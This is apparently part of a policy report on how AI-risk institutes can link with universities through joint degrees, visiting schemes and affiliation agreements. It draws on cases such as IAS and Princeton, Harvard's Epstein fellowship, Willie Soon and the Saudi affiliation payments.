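An institute that wants its name on the degree needs degree-granting authority, whether it awards the degree alone or jointly with a university.

The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, an independent nonprofit in Massachusetts, has run a joint graduate programme with MIT since 1968. Staff from both institutions select the students, who can have a supervisor at either. MIT and Woods Hole award the doctorate together, so Woods Hole needed its own degree-granting authority. Ontario's exception for partnerships would not cover a jointly awarded degree, because it allows only the authorised partner to confer the degree.

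A joint degree gives the institute public credit for its teaching, but the university must be willing to share its most valuable credential. Woods Hole had research ships and a large staff of ocean scientists to offer MIT. Few AI-risk institutes have anything that a leading computer science department would find so hard to replace. Access to unreleased AI models might be an exception, but the companies that own them could withdraw it.

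The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago awards its own doctorate in computer science. It opened in 2003 on the University of Chicago's campus, with an endowment from its parent institute in Japan. It has its own faculty, and its students can also take courses at the university. The institute doesn't need the university's approval to admit students, but its graduates don't receive a University of Chicago degree.

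| | Perimeter's master's programme | MIT–Woods Hole | Toyota institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the students? | Perimeter, within Waterloo's rules | Both institutions | The institute |
| Who teaches them? | Perimeter | Both institutions | The institute, with some courses at the university |
| Whose degree is it? | Waterloo's | Both institutions' | The institute's |
| What does the institute need? | An agreement with the university | An agreement and its own degree-granting authority | Its own degree-granting authority and long-term money |

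The Toyota model gives an institute the most control, and its focus on computer science makes it a natural example for technical AI-risk research. But a new institute would be asking students to spend about five years on a degree most employers had never heard of. It would also have to pay for admissions, student records and accreditation by an outside body. An AI-risk institute without a permanent endowment should let a university award the degree.

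### What an AI-risk institute would gain

The institute's main gain from a degree partnership would probably be recruits. Many people who want to work on AI risk have a background in another subject, and a master's year would let the institute train them and see their work before offering them a job. Fellowships that award no degree do this more cheaply and quickly, so the institute should ask what the degree would add for the people it hopes to attract.

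A degree would help some applicants a lot. A student from a poorer country may be able to get a student visa for a master's programme but not for an informal fellowship. Government departments may require a master's degree for certain jobs, and someone who later leaves AI safety would still have a qualification in computer science or public policy. An applicant who already has a doctorate in machine learning would gain little from another degree.

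A degree programme would also force the institute to decide what people in its field need to know. PSI could draw on a core of physics that nearly every department teaches. AI safety has no equally settled core, and a course might combine machine learning, security, law and international relations in many proportions. Writing the syllabus could help define the subject, and other universities could copy it. But if the institute's own theories dominated the course, students might mistake them for a consensus. A university committee and a few outside lecturers who disagree with the institute would reduce that danger.

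### Doctoral training in AI safety

Doctoral training in AI safety can divide the work much as Perimeter does. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen is a nonprofit AI research institute in southern Germany with groups working on AI safety. Doctoral students there do their research in an institute group, but a university awards the doctorate. Some join a graduate school that the nearby Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems runs with the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart. This way, the institute does not need to create its own programme, and its students get courses and colleagues outside their research group.

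Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal, has a double application similar to Perimeter's. Prospective students ask Mila for a supervisor and apply separately to a university, such as the Université de Montréal or McGill, which awards the degree. Most of Mila's research is not about AI risk, but a student can write a thesis on AI safety if a supervisor there works on it.

British universities have also set up doctoral centres. King's College London and Imperial College London run one in safe and trusted AI, and the University of York runs one on assuring the safety of autonomous systems. These centres cover many ordinary engineering problems as well as the catastrophic risks that an AI-risk institute studies. An institute might be able to take part by proposing a thesis topic, hosting a student for a few months or providing a second supervisor. The university would remain responsible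 for the student's degree.

ELLIS and Mila both have close ties to nearby universities and employ or share researchers whom those universities already consider suitable supervisors. A policy institute whose staff have no doctorates would find it much harder to set up a degree partnership. It might need a university professor as the main supervisor, with its own expert as an adviser.

### Approval, admissions and changes to the course

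A university can take more than a year to approve a new degree, since departments, faculty committees and often an outside quality body have to review it. An AI-risk institute can avoid much of this review by following Perimeter and using a degree the university already awards, such as a master's in computer science with specialised courses. The title would be less specific to AI safety, but employers would recognise it.

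The university's committees could also slow down later changes. A course on testing AI models may be out of date within a year, so the agreement should let the institute change readings, assignments and lecturers without the university's approval. A broad course title such as "Topics in AI Safety" leaves more room for these changes than a detailed syllabus. The university will reasonably want to approve changes to the number of courses, the pass mark or the final project.

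Admission rules could exclude some of the people the institute most wants, such as someone who left a history degree, taught themselves machine learning and then published good research. Before it advertises, the institute should find out whether the university can admit such a person, who decides and how long the decision takes. Perimeter raises problems at the shortlist stage, which is better than promising a place that the university may refuse.

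### If the institute runs out of money

A research project can stop when a grant ends, but students have arranged their lives around finishing a degree. They are the university's students too, so it will have to deal with them if the institute closes. The university is likely to ask how the institute would pay for the rest of their studies.

An institute offering a one-year master's programme is safest if it has the whole year's money before it offers any places. At PSI's scale, that means C$962,500 for student support, minus whatever the university covers, plus the cost of teaching. The institute can then decide each year whether to admit another class.

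Doctoral students need a longer commitment. Suppose that an institute closes while it is supporting five students, each with two years left. At the value of Waterloo's scholarship for Perimeter students, they would need between C$230,000 and C$320,000 to finish, plus tuition:

- At the lower rate, 5 students × 2 years × C$23,000 = C$230,000.
- At the higher rate, 5 students × 2 years × C$32,000 = C$320,000.

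As with a joint appointment, a reserve or a donor's guarantee could cover this. The agreement should also name a second supervisor at the university for each student from the start. Otherwise a student could be left without a supervisor even while the institute still has money, for instance if the institute's supervisor takes another job or the university doesn't renew that person's adjunct post. An institute that can't raise the reserve can still co-supervise students the university funds.

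## Setting up visiting arrangements

A visiting arrangement requires less of a university than a joint appointment or a degree partnership, because the university doesn't have to share a professorship or a degree. The Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton, New Jersey, which has always been independent of nearby Princeton University, has relied on visitors since it opened in 1933. It has about thirty permanent professors and no students of its own, and each year it hosts about 200 scholars from other institutions, whom it calls members.

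### The institute's links to Princeton

The Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) is affiliated with Princeton University mostly by custom, but they have at least one formal agreement, which covers library access. It lets IAS members and their partners borrow Princeton's books and use its online subscriptions, according to IAS's *Research Support for Partners/Spouses*. IAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes close ties but "no formal links between the two institutions", which is accurate about control, since IAS has its own board, staff and money. The two also sponsor lectures together, as The Daily Princetonian's *The Institute for Advanced Study* (2003) reported.

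The fullest account of how this came about is Beatrice Stern's *A History of the Institute for Advanced Study 1930-1950*, which IAS commissioned in 1955. When Stern delivered it in 1964, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought it accurate but unflattering and declined to publish it, according to IAS. The book is probably more trustworthy than most official histories because it did not flatter the institute that commissioned it.

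Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Fuld founded IAS in 1930 with money from the sale of their department store in Newark. They insisted on a site in New Jersey, preferably in Newark. Their director, Abraham Flexner, wanted to be near Princeton, where a new institute could save money and join an academic community already strong in mathematics.

Princeton offered IAS rooms in Fine Hall, the university's new mathematics building. The institute's first school, in mathematics, worked there from 1933 until IAS completed its own building in 1939, according to Shen's *Dear Mr. Mudd*. In its notice of the opening, Princeton Alumni Weekly described the building as "loaned" and said IAS had "no organic connection with Princeton". Time's *Education* also called it a loan. Stern, however, calls IAS "a paying guest", so it apparently paid something, though the amount is unclear. IAS also contributed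 $2,000 a year to the *Annals of Mathematics*, which the two institutions edited together.

Sharing a building helped the mathematicians more than a written agreement could have. Students at either institution could use the opportunities of both without paying an extra fee. Between 60 and 75 people came to tea every afternoon. *Adventures in Fine Hall* (Graham, 2017) quotes a former student who found the place "fearsome and frightening" until he met everyone at the teas.

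An institute that only borrows rooms from a university still has to worry about the university's opinion of it. Flexner warned Albert Einstein, the institute's most famous professor, and his wife that publicity about their activities outside research could harm the university as well as the institute. When President Roosevelt invited Einstein to visit, Flexner even declined for him without asking. Einstein threatened to leave unless he could live as he liked, and Flexner gave way.

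### Recruiting from the neighbour

When the institute opened, the only professors present were Oswald Veblen, James Alexander and John von Neumann, who had all come from Princeton's mathematics department. Einstein and Hermann Weyl arrived later that autumn.

The first move caused little trouble. Veblen accepted a post in June 1932 with the approval of Luther Eisenhart, the dean who led the department. Veblen thought people should be able to move freely in both directions. Eisenhart largely agreed, arguing that losing a professor would hurt Princeton only if its trustees didn't let him hire a good replacement. Flexner was more cautious, and wrote that moving scholars from one square of the checkerboard to another did nothing for American scholarship.

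Veblen then went ahead on his own and in December 1932 asked Alexander, a close friend, whether he would join the institute. Another Princeton mathematician, Solomon Lefschetz, wanted the same job. Eisenhart got to choose between them, and he kept Lefschetz at Princeton. In January Flexner told von Neumann that the institute would not appoint him. Three days later Weyl withdrew from his appointment, and before the end of the month the institute gave von Neumann a professorship after all.

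Many people at Princeton were angry, partly about money. Veblen's salary had risen by half, to $15,000, and the institute had promised his wife a pension if she outlived him, which few Princeton professors could expect. Bamberger and his advisers eventually secretly promised Princeton's acting president that the institute would hire no more of its professors. Princeton's next president later said that its professors had to be as free to better themselves as Harvard's were, though the secret promise may have left them less free.

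Despite the promise, the two institutions still interfered with each other's hiring. In 1934 Princeton offered a chair to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. He refused because he expected a better offer from the institute, including a pension for his wife. Flexner had no such offer to make, and Schrödinger got neither job.

Flexner also felt he owed Princeton something for the mathematicians, and this influenced what the institute studied. For its school of humanities he relied on Charles Rufus Morey, who chaired Princeton's department of art and archaeology. Morey suggested that the institute fill the gaps in his department's research, and argued against starting separate fields such as Egyptian archaeology. The first two scholars Flexner nominated, Benjamin Meritt and Erwin Panofsky, were both on Morey's list. They were excellent appointments, but a department with no formal power over the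 institute had largely chosen its subjects. When the nominations were discussed at a meeting in 1935, someone raised the need for "a more definite understanding" with Princeton's trustees.

An AI-risk institute should reach that understanding before hiring anyone from its partner, but should not copy the secret promise. In the United States, an agreement between employers not to hire each other's staff can break competition law. Duke University, which denied wrongdoing, agreed in 2019 to pay $54.5 million to settle a lawsuit alleging such an agreement between its medical school and the University of North Carolina's. A safer arrangement would let anyone move, give the university a semester's notice, and perhaps have the institute pay for temporary teaching. This would also address Eisenhart's concern, which was replacing people rather than keeping them.

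### How the members' system works

Flexner had expected the first visitors to be young people fresh from their doctorates, but only two of the 21 he described to his trustees in January 1934 were. The rest had been teaching, some for eight or ten years, and several were already assistant or associate professors at leading universities. They wanted the company of other mathematicians and a year without routine duties.

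Some visitors covered their own expenses and paid a $100 fee. Others had fellowships from bodies such as the Rockefeller Foundation. The rest were on leave at half pay, and the institute made up some of the difference.

The half-pay scheme was Veblen's idea, and Flexner disliked it at first because a small institute would be subsidising rich universities such as Harvard. Veblen persuaded him that some of the best candidates were too junior for a sabbatical. Flexner then argued to Marston Morse, a Harvard mathematician, that sabbaticals often came too late in a career to matter much. But the scheme required the home university to keep the visitor's job open. Morse could not promise that Harvard would employ one instructor the following year, so the instructor did not come.

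In its second bulletin, in February 1933, the institute gave preference to mature researchers who already held secure university posts and so had jobs to return to. In 1935 the professors agreed to make clear in invitations that the institute owed a member nothing after the appointment ended. This protected both sides, since a visitor who gives up a job for a one-year stay soon comes to depend on the institute or resent it.

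The professors of each school chose its members. This kept standards high, but it could leave a minority field without money. The mathematics school had about $30,000 a year for stipends. For two years it reserved $10,000 of that for mathematical physics, then stopped at Veblen's request. In February 1937 Einstein asked for $600 so that the physicist Leopold Infeld could work with him for another year, and his colleagues turned him down. Infeld instead supported himself by writing a popular history of physics with Einstein. An AI-risk institute with both computer scientists and lawyers could easily repeat this mistake and should consider reserving part of its visitor budget for each field.

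Most members now receive a stipend from the institute, while others bring money from their universities or governments. The institute also provides housing, and in 2003 it had 169 apartments for scholars and their families, with a nursery school next door. Housing matters to a visiting scheme because a professor with children will rarely move for six months without it.

### Which way the prestige flows

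In its early years IAS gained standing from Princeton, whose mathematicians it hired and whose building it used, but it gained more from Einstein. Stern writes that the institute was an abstraction in Flexner's mind until Einstein accepted, and that the promise of his presence immediately gave it "the stamp of greatness". The university benefited too. Stern quotes an October 1932 editorial in its alumni magazine, which argued that Princeton should be glad to have Einstein in town rather than in Berlin, whoever paid him. People soon assumed that the university was paying him, and Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Albert Einstein; Only a Guest* (1933) complained about this.

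Today, the institute gives its visitors more prestige than it gets from their universities. Other academics see a membership as a sign that a committee of distinguished professors chose this person over many others. But the institute also benefits from what members do elsewhere. It counts 46 of the first 64 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, among its past and present professors, members and long-term visitors. That total can include someone who spent one year there and did the prize-winning work at a university. It also partly reflects good selection, since a committee that picks promising mathematicians will pick some future medallists whether or not the visit helps them.

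Leaders of the Institute for Advanced Study have been fairly open that its visitors' later work is done elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times article *Scholars Nurture Einstein's Legacy at Institute* reported that the institute had 3,300 former scholars at universities around the world, and quoted a description of its contribution as yeast: "The bread gets baked elsewhere." An institute can reasonably be proud of former visitors, provided it says how long they stayed and doesn't take credit for their later work.

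### What an AI-risk institute cannot copy

The founders' first $5 million was worth roughly $100 million in today's money. It easily covered the first appointments:

1. Einstein, Veblen and Weyl each earned $15,000 a year: 3 × $15,000 = $45,000.
2. Alexander and von Neumann each earned $10,000: 2 × $10,000 = $20,000.
3. With $30,000 for members' stipends, the total was $95,000, or 1.9% of the endowment.

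Flexner could therefore negotiate with Princeton without asking it for money. Few AI-risk institutes have an endowment. In Wallsten's plan, the visitors' stipends alone would cost between $1 million and $2.25 million a year. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would need $25 million to $56 million to cover them.

The institute also hired when the Depression had left its competitors short of money. Robert Millikan of the California Institute of Technology told Flexner that he would have offered Einstein a permanent post if he could have afforded it. Weyl finally came because Hitler had taken power, and Panofsky because the Nazis had dismissed him from Hamburg. A new AI-risk institute, by contrast, has to compete for researchers with some of the richest companies in the world.

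Flexner's choice of subject helped as well. He began with mathematics partly because mathematicians agreed remarkably well about who was best in their field, so his first appointments impressed nearly everyone whose opinion mattered. Researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and which work reduces the danger, so a list of eminent visitors that impresses one group may look partisan to another. Mathematicians also needed little more than an office and a blackboard, whereas visitors who test AI models need computing power and sometimes access to models that companies won't release.

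An AI-risk institute could still copy the cheaper parts of the system, such as half-pay leave and shared tea. An office within walking distance of a computer science department might help it more than a formal agreement with a department an hour away.

### Santa Fe's external professors

The Santa Fe Institute, which Wallsten uses as a model, studies complex systems such as economies and ecosystems. It has roughly a hundred external professors, several times the number of its resident faculty. They keep their title for renewable terms, even when they are at their home universities. An IAS member, by contrast, lives at the institute for a term or a year and then leaves.

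Santa Fe's scientific leadership appoints external professors, usually from people who have already worked with its researchers. Their duties are light. They visit, organise workshops, collaborate with residents and postdoctoral researchers, and suggest new people to invite. An institute with a small budget can get a wide range of expertise this way, because it pays for travel and meetings while the professors' employers pay their salaries.

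Visiting arrangements suit AI risk because the field draws on many disciplines. A small institute couldn't employ specialists in export controls, computer security and the history of arms treaties, but it might get two weeks a year from each. It couldn't rely on them for urgent work, though, such as answering a government's request for comments on a draft law within days, because university duties like marking exams would come first.

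The larger danger is that the list of visitors becomes an advertisement. A hundred professors from famous universities make an institute look impressive, but outsiders can't tell which of them still visit. Renewable terms help only if the institute lets some appointments lapse.

### Jeffrey Epstein's fellowship at Harvard

A visiting title can also lend a university's credibility to someone who hasn't earned it. In May 2020 Harvard published *Report Concerning Jeffrey E. Epstein's Connections to Harvard University*, by its general counsel Diane Lopez and two other lawyers. Epstein, a financier, pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting a minor for prostitution, and died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. He gave Harvard $9.1 million between 1998 and 2008.

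Harvard's psychology department admitted Epstein as a visiting fellow for the academic year 2005–06. The title was meant for independent researchers, but he had no university degree. Lopez and her colleagues found that he lacked the usual qualifications of a visiting fellow and was not qualified to pursue the course of study he proposed. The department's chair, Stephen Kosslyn, supported his application. Epstein had earlier given $200,000 towards Kosslyn's research. Epstein did very little of the proposed work, but Harvard admitted him for a second year. He withdrew after his arrest in 2006.

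Besides his fellowship, Epstein had an office, a key card and a passcode at Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics, a research centre he had helped to fund with $6.5 million. Harvard's president decided after Epstein's conviction to accept no more of his money, but Epstein visited the centre more than 40 times between 2010 and 2018. The programme also put a flattering page about him on its website at his publicist's request.

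The report recommended clearer procedures for deciding whether to accept gifts from controversial donors. Harvard gave about $200,000 of Epstein's unspent money to organisations that help victims of trafficking and sexual assault. In 2021 the university closed the programme and barred its director, Martin Nowak, from starting new research projects or taking on new students for at least two years.

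Better rules on gifts alone would not have prevented the fellowship, because a person who had received a donor's money could also vouch for the donor's scholarship. A small AI-risk institute is more exposed to this conflict of interest than Harvard was, because it may have one large donor, no admissions office, and a director who knows the donor socially. The simplest rule is that nobody who funds the institute can hold a visiting title there. If that seems too strict for a donor who really is a researcher, people with no interest in the gift should decide, and the institute should publish both the gift and the appointment.

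### Choices for a visiting scheme

Most universities grant leave by the semester or the year, so a semester is a sensible minimum stay for professors who teach. Three months may be enough for someone testing a particular AI model, and the model could be replaced before a longer stay ends. Visits of a week or two are useful for workshops, but the institute should call these guests speakers or participants.

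Every candidate should submit a short proposal and name someone at the institute who wants to work with them. A committee with at least one member from outside the institute should then choose the visitors. It should hold famous candidates to the same standard, because they are the most likely to be invited without anyone asking what they will do.

Pay determines who can come. An unpaid scheme mostly attracts people from rich universities, or people with money of their own. Half-pay leave is good value for the institute. Suppose that a professor earns $160,000 and that the university also spends 30% of that on benefits:

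1. During a year's leave at half pay, the university pays $80,000 in salary and continues the benefits.
2. The institute pays the other $80,000.
3. Hiring the professor outright would cost the institute $160,000 + (30% × $160,000) = $208,000.

The institute therefore gets a year of the professor's time for about 38% of the full cost. The university may be glad to agree, since it has $80,000 left over to pay for teaching. But it may not pay full benefits to someone on half salary, so the professor should check before accepting.

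A visitor's title should include dates, as in "Visiting Fellow, 2026–27", so that it expires automatically. A plain title is better than "visiting professor", which readers may mistake for a university appointment. The institute can keep a separate list of former visitors, with the dates of their stays.

The home university should approve the leave in writing and confirm that the visitor can return to their job. It should also settle questions common to all joint appointments, such as who owns the code and which affiliation comes first on papers. US federal agencies such as the NSF require grant applicants to disclose outside appointments, even unpaid ones. If the visitor will see confidential information from an AI company, the university should know that some of the work may never be published.

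Once a year, the institute should check whether its visitors work there or only lend their names. For each visitor listed on its website, it can record the weeks they spent at the institute and one thing they did with its staff, such as a paper, an experiment or a workshop. An average can hide absences. If six of 30 listed fellows came for 12 weeks each and the other 24 never came, the average is still 2.4 weeks. The institute should remove from the website anyone who never came, unless they contributed from a distance, as a good external professor might.

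Attendance alone proves little, since Epstein had an office and made 40 visits, which would have looked impressive on a form. Asking whether the visitor's colleagues at the institute can describe the work reveals more.

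## Agreeing the use of the name, the limits of control and the end of the link

Joint appointments, degree partnerships and visiting arrangements all give an institute a reason to mention a university in public, and the affiliation agreement should say how it may do so. The agreement should also cover publication, conflicts of interest, donors, liability and what happens when the link ends. Few of these agreements are public, so the best guide to their wording is a handful of cases in which a link caused trouble.

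### The name and the logo

People often mistake an affiliated institute for part of the university, even after being corrected. In March 1933 Princeton Alumni Weekly complained that people still misunderstood Einstein's position "in spite of numerous correct announcements". It said he was only a "distinguished guest" at Princeton, and that the university could take "neither credit nor blame" for anything the Institute for Advanced Study did. The magazine had in mind both alumni who feared Einstein's political ideas and those who wanted Princeton to have the credit for employing the most famous mathematician in the world.

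The confusion can also continue after the link ends. In March 2026, years after GovAI had left Oxford, Wallsten listed "Oxford's GovAI" next to "Georgetown's CSET". Georgetown does host CSET, so a reader would assume that Oxford could close GovAI as it closed the Future of Humanity Institute. Wallsten had more reason than most people to get this right, because his paper was about how institutes can escape university control. The similar name of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, which he cites elsewhere in the paper, may have misled him.

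Universities have strict rules about the use of their names, though they wrote many of them with advertisers and student clubs in mind. The University of Missouri System (1982) forbids anyone to have its name "identified in any way with the aims, policies, programs, products or opinions" of any organisation, unless the university's president makes an exception and sets the conditions. Read literally, this would stop an institute from calling itself affiliated without the president's consent. The University of Arkansas limits the use of its name to "activities that are in fact activities of the university", and an independent institute's report is not one of these. SMU's *Use of University Name* bars staff from using the name in any publication that could imply the university endorses a project, so a joint appointee there should be careful about how the cover of an institute report uses SMU's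 name.

The rule most likely to cause trouble is one that gives a university final approval over what outsiders write about it. For example, *16.3.6 Use of the University Names and Marks by Third Parties*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan, gives the university's communications office "the right of final approval of all texts and images" that outsiders propose about the university. This is reasonable for an advertisement, but in an affiliation agreement it could let a press officer hold up a report on AI companies because the acknowledgements mention the university.

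The solution is for the university to approve one description of the link when it signs the agreement, and to have no say over the documents in which the description appears. For example:

> The Institute is an independent non-profit affiliated with the University of X. The University does not manage the Institute or review its publications.

The institute can then print these two sentences in every report and on its website. Readers can't tell from a crest alone what the affiliation involves, so the crest should appear only beside the description. The university should use the same wording when it publicises the institute's work, because a press release about "our AI safety researchers" would create the same confusion.

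### Willie Soon, the "Harvard scientist"

Wei-Hock "Willie" Soon is an astrophysicist who argued that changes in the sun explain global warming better than human activity does. His papers listed his affiliation as the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, and groups opposed to government regulation shortened this to "Harvard scientist". According to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Climate Crusader's Profitable Link to Harvard Exposed* (2015), even Harvard's student newspaper did so.

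He worked for the Smithsonian Institution, a federally administered group of museums and research centres, and had never held a Harvard appointment. The centre's director, Charles Alcock, told the Chronicle that legally there was "no such entity", because the name referred mainly to facilities that Harvard and the Smithsonian shared.

Harvard and the Smithsonian had caused much of the confusion themselves. Soon's email address ended in "cfa.harvard.edu". John Kress, a senior Smithsonian official, acknowledged that the blurring might bring the Smithsonian "more prestige". The Smithsonian had about 700 people at the shared observatories, compared with Harvard's 200.

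At least one opponent thought the name had won over an audience. Stephen Mulkey, then at the University of Idaho, debated Soon in Boise in 2010, representing the view of nearly all climate scientists. In Inside Climate News' *A Weak Link to Harvard-Smithsonian Gave Star Power to Climate Contrarian*, he said the audience had heard a Harvard scientist say that all the others were lying. Mulkey also described the audience as pro-industry, so it might have preferred Soon's message whoever delivered it. The sociologist Robert Brulle suggested in the same article that prestige may not sway scholars but does work "in the minds of the public". The peer-review experiments didn't test the public, so they don't show whether he is right.

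Harvard said only that when it learns of a possible misuse of its name, it communicates its "expectations" to those involved. It could do little more because it did not employ the man. An AI-risk institute can easily avoid part of this problem by using its own email domain. Its joint appointees should use their university addresses only for university work.

### The Saudi payments for affiliation lines

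Soon's affiliation line was accurate but easy to misread. Other researchers have taken money to list a university where they barely worked. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, *Science* showed in 2011 that Saudi universities were paying well-known foreign scientists to list them as a second affiliation and visit for a few days a year. Times Higher Education's *Secondary affiliations lift King Abdulaziz University in rankings* reports that 122 highly cited researchers listed King Abdulaziz University this way, the most of any institution.

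The universities wanted a higher place in the Shanghai ranking, which rewards a university for each of its researchers on a list of the world's most cited scientists. When the ranking stopped counting secondary affiliations, some researchers began listing a Saudi university as their primary affiliation while keeping their real jobs elsewhere.

The Spanish newspaper El País exposed this in 2023. SIRIS Academic's *The affiliation game between Spanish and Saudi Arabian higher education research institutions* (2023) describes the best-known case, Rafael Luque, a chemist and full-time civil servant at the University of Córdoba. The university suspended him without pay for 13 years over his incorrect affiliations. According to a summary of a later El País article, *Dozens of the world's most cited scientists stop falsely claiming to work in Saudi Arabia*, the payments were up to €70,000 a year.

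Clarivate, the company that now publishes the list, tightened its checks, and the Saudi numbers fell sharply. SIRIS Academic's *A turning point for Saudi Arabian affiliations in the 2023 Highly Cited* (2023) counted 109 researchers with a Saudi primary affiliation in 2022 and 76 a year later. KAUST (2025), a Saudi science university, reported that 16 of its researchers were on the 2025 list and made up 59% of the country's total, which implies a total of about 27. Figures in Arab News' *KAUST leads Saudi universities with 16 researchers on Clarivate’s 2026 Highly Cited* (2026) imply a total of about 23 in 2026. King Saud University had 32 researchers on the list in 2023 and one in 2026, and King Abdulaziz University went from 31 in 2022 to none.

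False affiliations don't explain the whole fall. Clarivate also removes researchers for other reasons, such as excessive self-citation and retracted papers, and Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* reports that Clarivate excluded 2,400 people worldwide in 2025. SIRIS Academic could not tell why 52 of the Saudi researchers disappeared from the 2023 list. But the difference between universities suggests that affiliations mattered. At KAUST, which has kept nearly all its places, only 11% of the listed researchers had a second affiliation abroad in 2023, compared with 68% at King Saud University.

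An AI-risk institute could make the same mistake by paying a famous professor a small retainer to be listed on all of that professor's papers. Its own staff could list a university where they hold an adjunct title but do no work. The agreement should allow an author to list an institution only if it supplied time, money or facilities for that paper, and should never link a payment to the number of papers carrying a name. Luque's suspension is also a good reason to get the main employer's written consent.

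### Publishing without prior approval

The agreement should state that the institute decides what it publishes, and that neither the university nor any donor can block or delay publication. It should avoid terms like those the Harvard-Smithsonian centre accepted for Soon's funding. The centre let Southern Company, an electric utility that burns coal, review Soon's studies before publication, and promised not to reveal the company's role without permission. A right to review doesn't include a right to veto, but Soon had to raise his entire salary from outside grants, so he had reason to care what a funder thought of a draft.

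An institute may still need to let others review a draft before it is published. An AI company that shared an unreleased model can fairly check whether the report reveals its secrets, and a university can check whether the report identifies a student who took part in a study. The agreement should limit each review to its purpose and set a deadline, perhaps 14 days, after which the institute may publish. Without a deadline, a slow reviewer could delay a comment on a draft law until it is too late to be useful.

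AI-risk institutes also need to plan for the reverse problem, in which the institute wants to withhold a result but the university's rules protect the author's right to publish it. For example, a joint appointee might find a way to make a chatbot help with weapons research, and the two employers might disagree about whether to release the details. Such a disagreement is hard to settle after the discovery. Before work begins on a sensitive project, the agreement should specify which employer's publication rules apply, and the researcher should accept them in writing.

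### Conflicts of interest and donors

The documents that exposed Soon's funding came from a public-records request. Campaigners could demand the Smithsonian's emails because it is a federal body, but they could not demand emails from most private institutes. Smithsonian Magazine's *Climate Change Researcher Received Funds From Fossil Fuel Industry* summarises what the New York Times found in the documents. At least 11 of Soon's papers since 2008 had failed to disclose the money, and at least eight of those appeared to break the journals' ethical rules. Soon said that money had never motivated any of his papers. *Climate Sceptic Researcher Probed Over Funding* (Goldenberg, 2015) reports that one journal later amended a 2009 article of his to show that an energy company had paid for it.

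Soon's employer, the Smithsonian, also had a conflict of interest. It kept most of the $1.2 million that came in over ten years to run its facilities, and Soon received less than half as salary. The Smithsonian did not require researchers to disclose financial conflicts in their papers.

The Smithsonian then ordered two reviews of its policies. Inside Climate News' *Smithsonian Revamps Disclosure Rules After Willie Soon Controversy* reports that, under the new rules, staff would have to disclose all their research funding in every publication, whatever the journal required. The Smithsonian would also check grant proposals for conflicts of interest before submitting them, and would use one set of basic terms for all grants, covering matters such as the freedom to publish. Neither review judged Soon himself. The Smithsonian's inspector general investigated him, but Inside Climate News' *Willie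 Soon Out of Headlines, but Still in the Crosshairs* explains that the result would become public only if it led to criminal charges.

An AI-risk institute could adopt all of these rules in its first week, when it has few grants to check. It should define funding broadly, since an AI company's gift of computing time or early access to a model can be worth more than a cash grant. Researchers should declare shares in AI companies to both employers. The institute should publish its donors' names, and if it must keep one private, it should tell the university in confidence. Otherwise the university's name might appear on work paid for by someone whose money it refuses, as Harvard refused Jeffrey Epstein's after his conviction.

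### What George Mason University risked

A university can also suffer from its link with an institute. The Mercatus Center is a free-market think tank on the campus of George Mason University, a public university in Virginia. The center is a separate non-profit with its own board. The industrialist Charles Koch and his foundation have supported both the center and the university.

In the American Association of University Professors' *George Mason University’s Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency*, Bethany Letiecq writes that Mercatus paid little or no rent, used the university's name freely and got tuition waivers for its staff, while the university had "virtually no oversight" of it. Letiecq led the association's chapter at the university and campaigned against the university's dealings with Koch, so this is a critic's account.

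For years, administrators at George Mason University denied that Koch's money compromised academic freedom. In April 2018, after students had sued for the records, the university's president emailed staff about several agreements it had accepted between 2003 and 2011. Naked Capitalism's *Tyler Cowen, Koch Brothers Funding, Mercatus Center, George Mason University* (2018) reprints the email, in which he wrote that the agreements gave donors "some participation in faculty selection and evaluation". All but the earliest left the final decision to the university, but he thought they still fell short of proper academic independence. CBS News reported that money from the newly released agreements paid the salaries of professors at the Mercatus Center.

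A committee then reviewed 314 gift agreements and found potential problems in 29 (about 9%). UnKoch My Campus, a campaign group, objected in *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018) that the committee had ignored centres like Mercatus. The Charles Koch Foundation replied that its agreements dated from 2006 to 2009 and had been obsolete for years, and that it no longer had any such role at any university. It added that the professors it had funded were among the university's most productive.

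The foundation may well be right about the professors, but the university still had to admit that its earlier assurances had been wrong. Most of its staff had never been able to read the agreements, which seems to be common. The University of Kentucky Senate's *Background Concerns about Koch Foundation Support* (2016) quotes an interim dean who warned in 2011 that a gift agreement, once settled, "becomes invisible in the faculty governance process". If an institute and a university publish their affiliation agreement on the day they sign it, they can't later face a scandal about its secret terms.

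A newer contract, the Charles Koch Foundation's *2018 George Mason University Economics Agreement* (2021), has better terms. The university alone selects and evaluates the professors, by its normal procedures, and Mercatus decides whether to accept them as its affiliates, so each body controls its own titles. An AI-risk institute could copy this clause almost word for word. The clause would not remove the donor's influence over which subjects the department hires in, a problem that MIT also faced with Whitehead.

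### Liability

Each side should be responsible for its own staff and its own publications. Suppose an institute's report accuses an AI company of hiding a failed safety test, and the company sues the institute for defamation. It may also sue the university, which has far more money and whose name is on the cover. A clear description of the link would help the university argue that it had nothing to do with the report.

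The university will probably still ask for an indemnity, a promise by the institute to pay the university's legal costs and any damages. An unlimited indemnity could bankrupt a small institute without protecting the university, because an institute with $1 million of insurance and $500,000 in reserves can't pay more than $1.5 million, whatever it has promised. A cap at the level of the institute's insurance is fairer, and the institute should check that its policy covers defamation, because general office policies often don't. It should ask for the same promise in return, although some American state universities can't legally give one.

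Some of a joint appointee's work may be uninsured, because each employer's policy may cover only work done for that employer. The agreement should specify whether the university or the institute insures the appointee on each project. Otherwise, if a researcher tests malicious code on the university's network for an institute report, for example, both insurers might refuse to pay for any damage.

### Notice, students and shared staff

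Either side should be able to end the link without proving that the other did something wrong. A year's notice fits the academic calendar and gives the institute time to replace what it will lose. The university will also want a right to leave at once in serious cases, such as fraud or a finding of research misconduct that the institute refuses to act on, and the agreement should list these cases.

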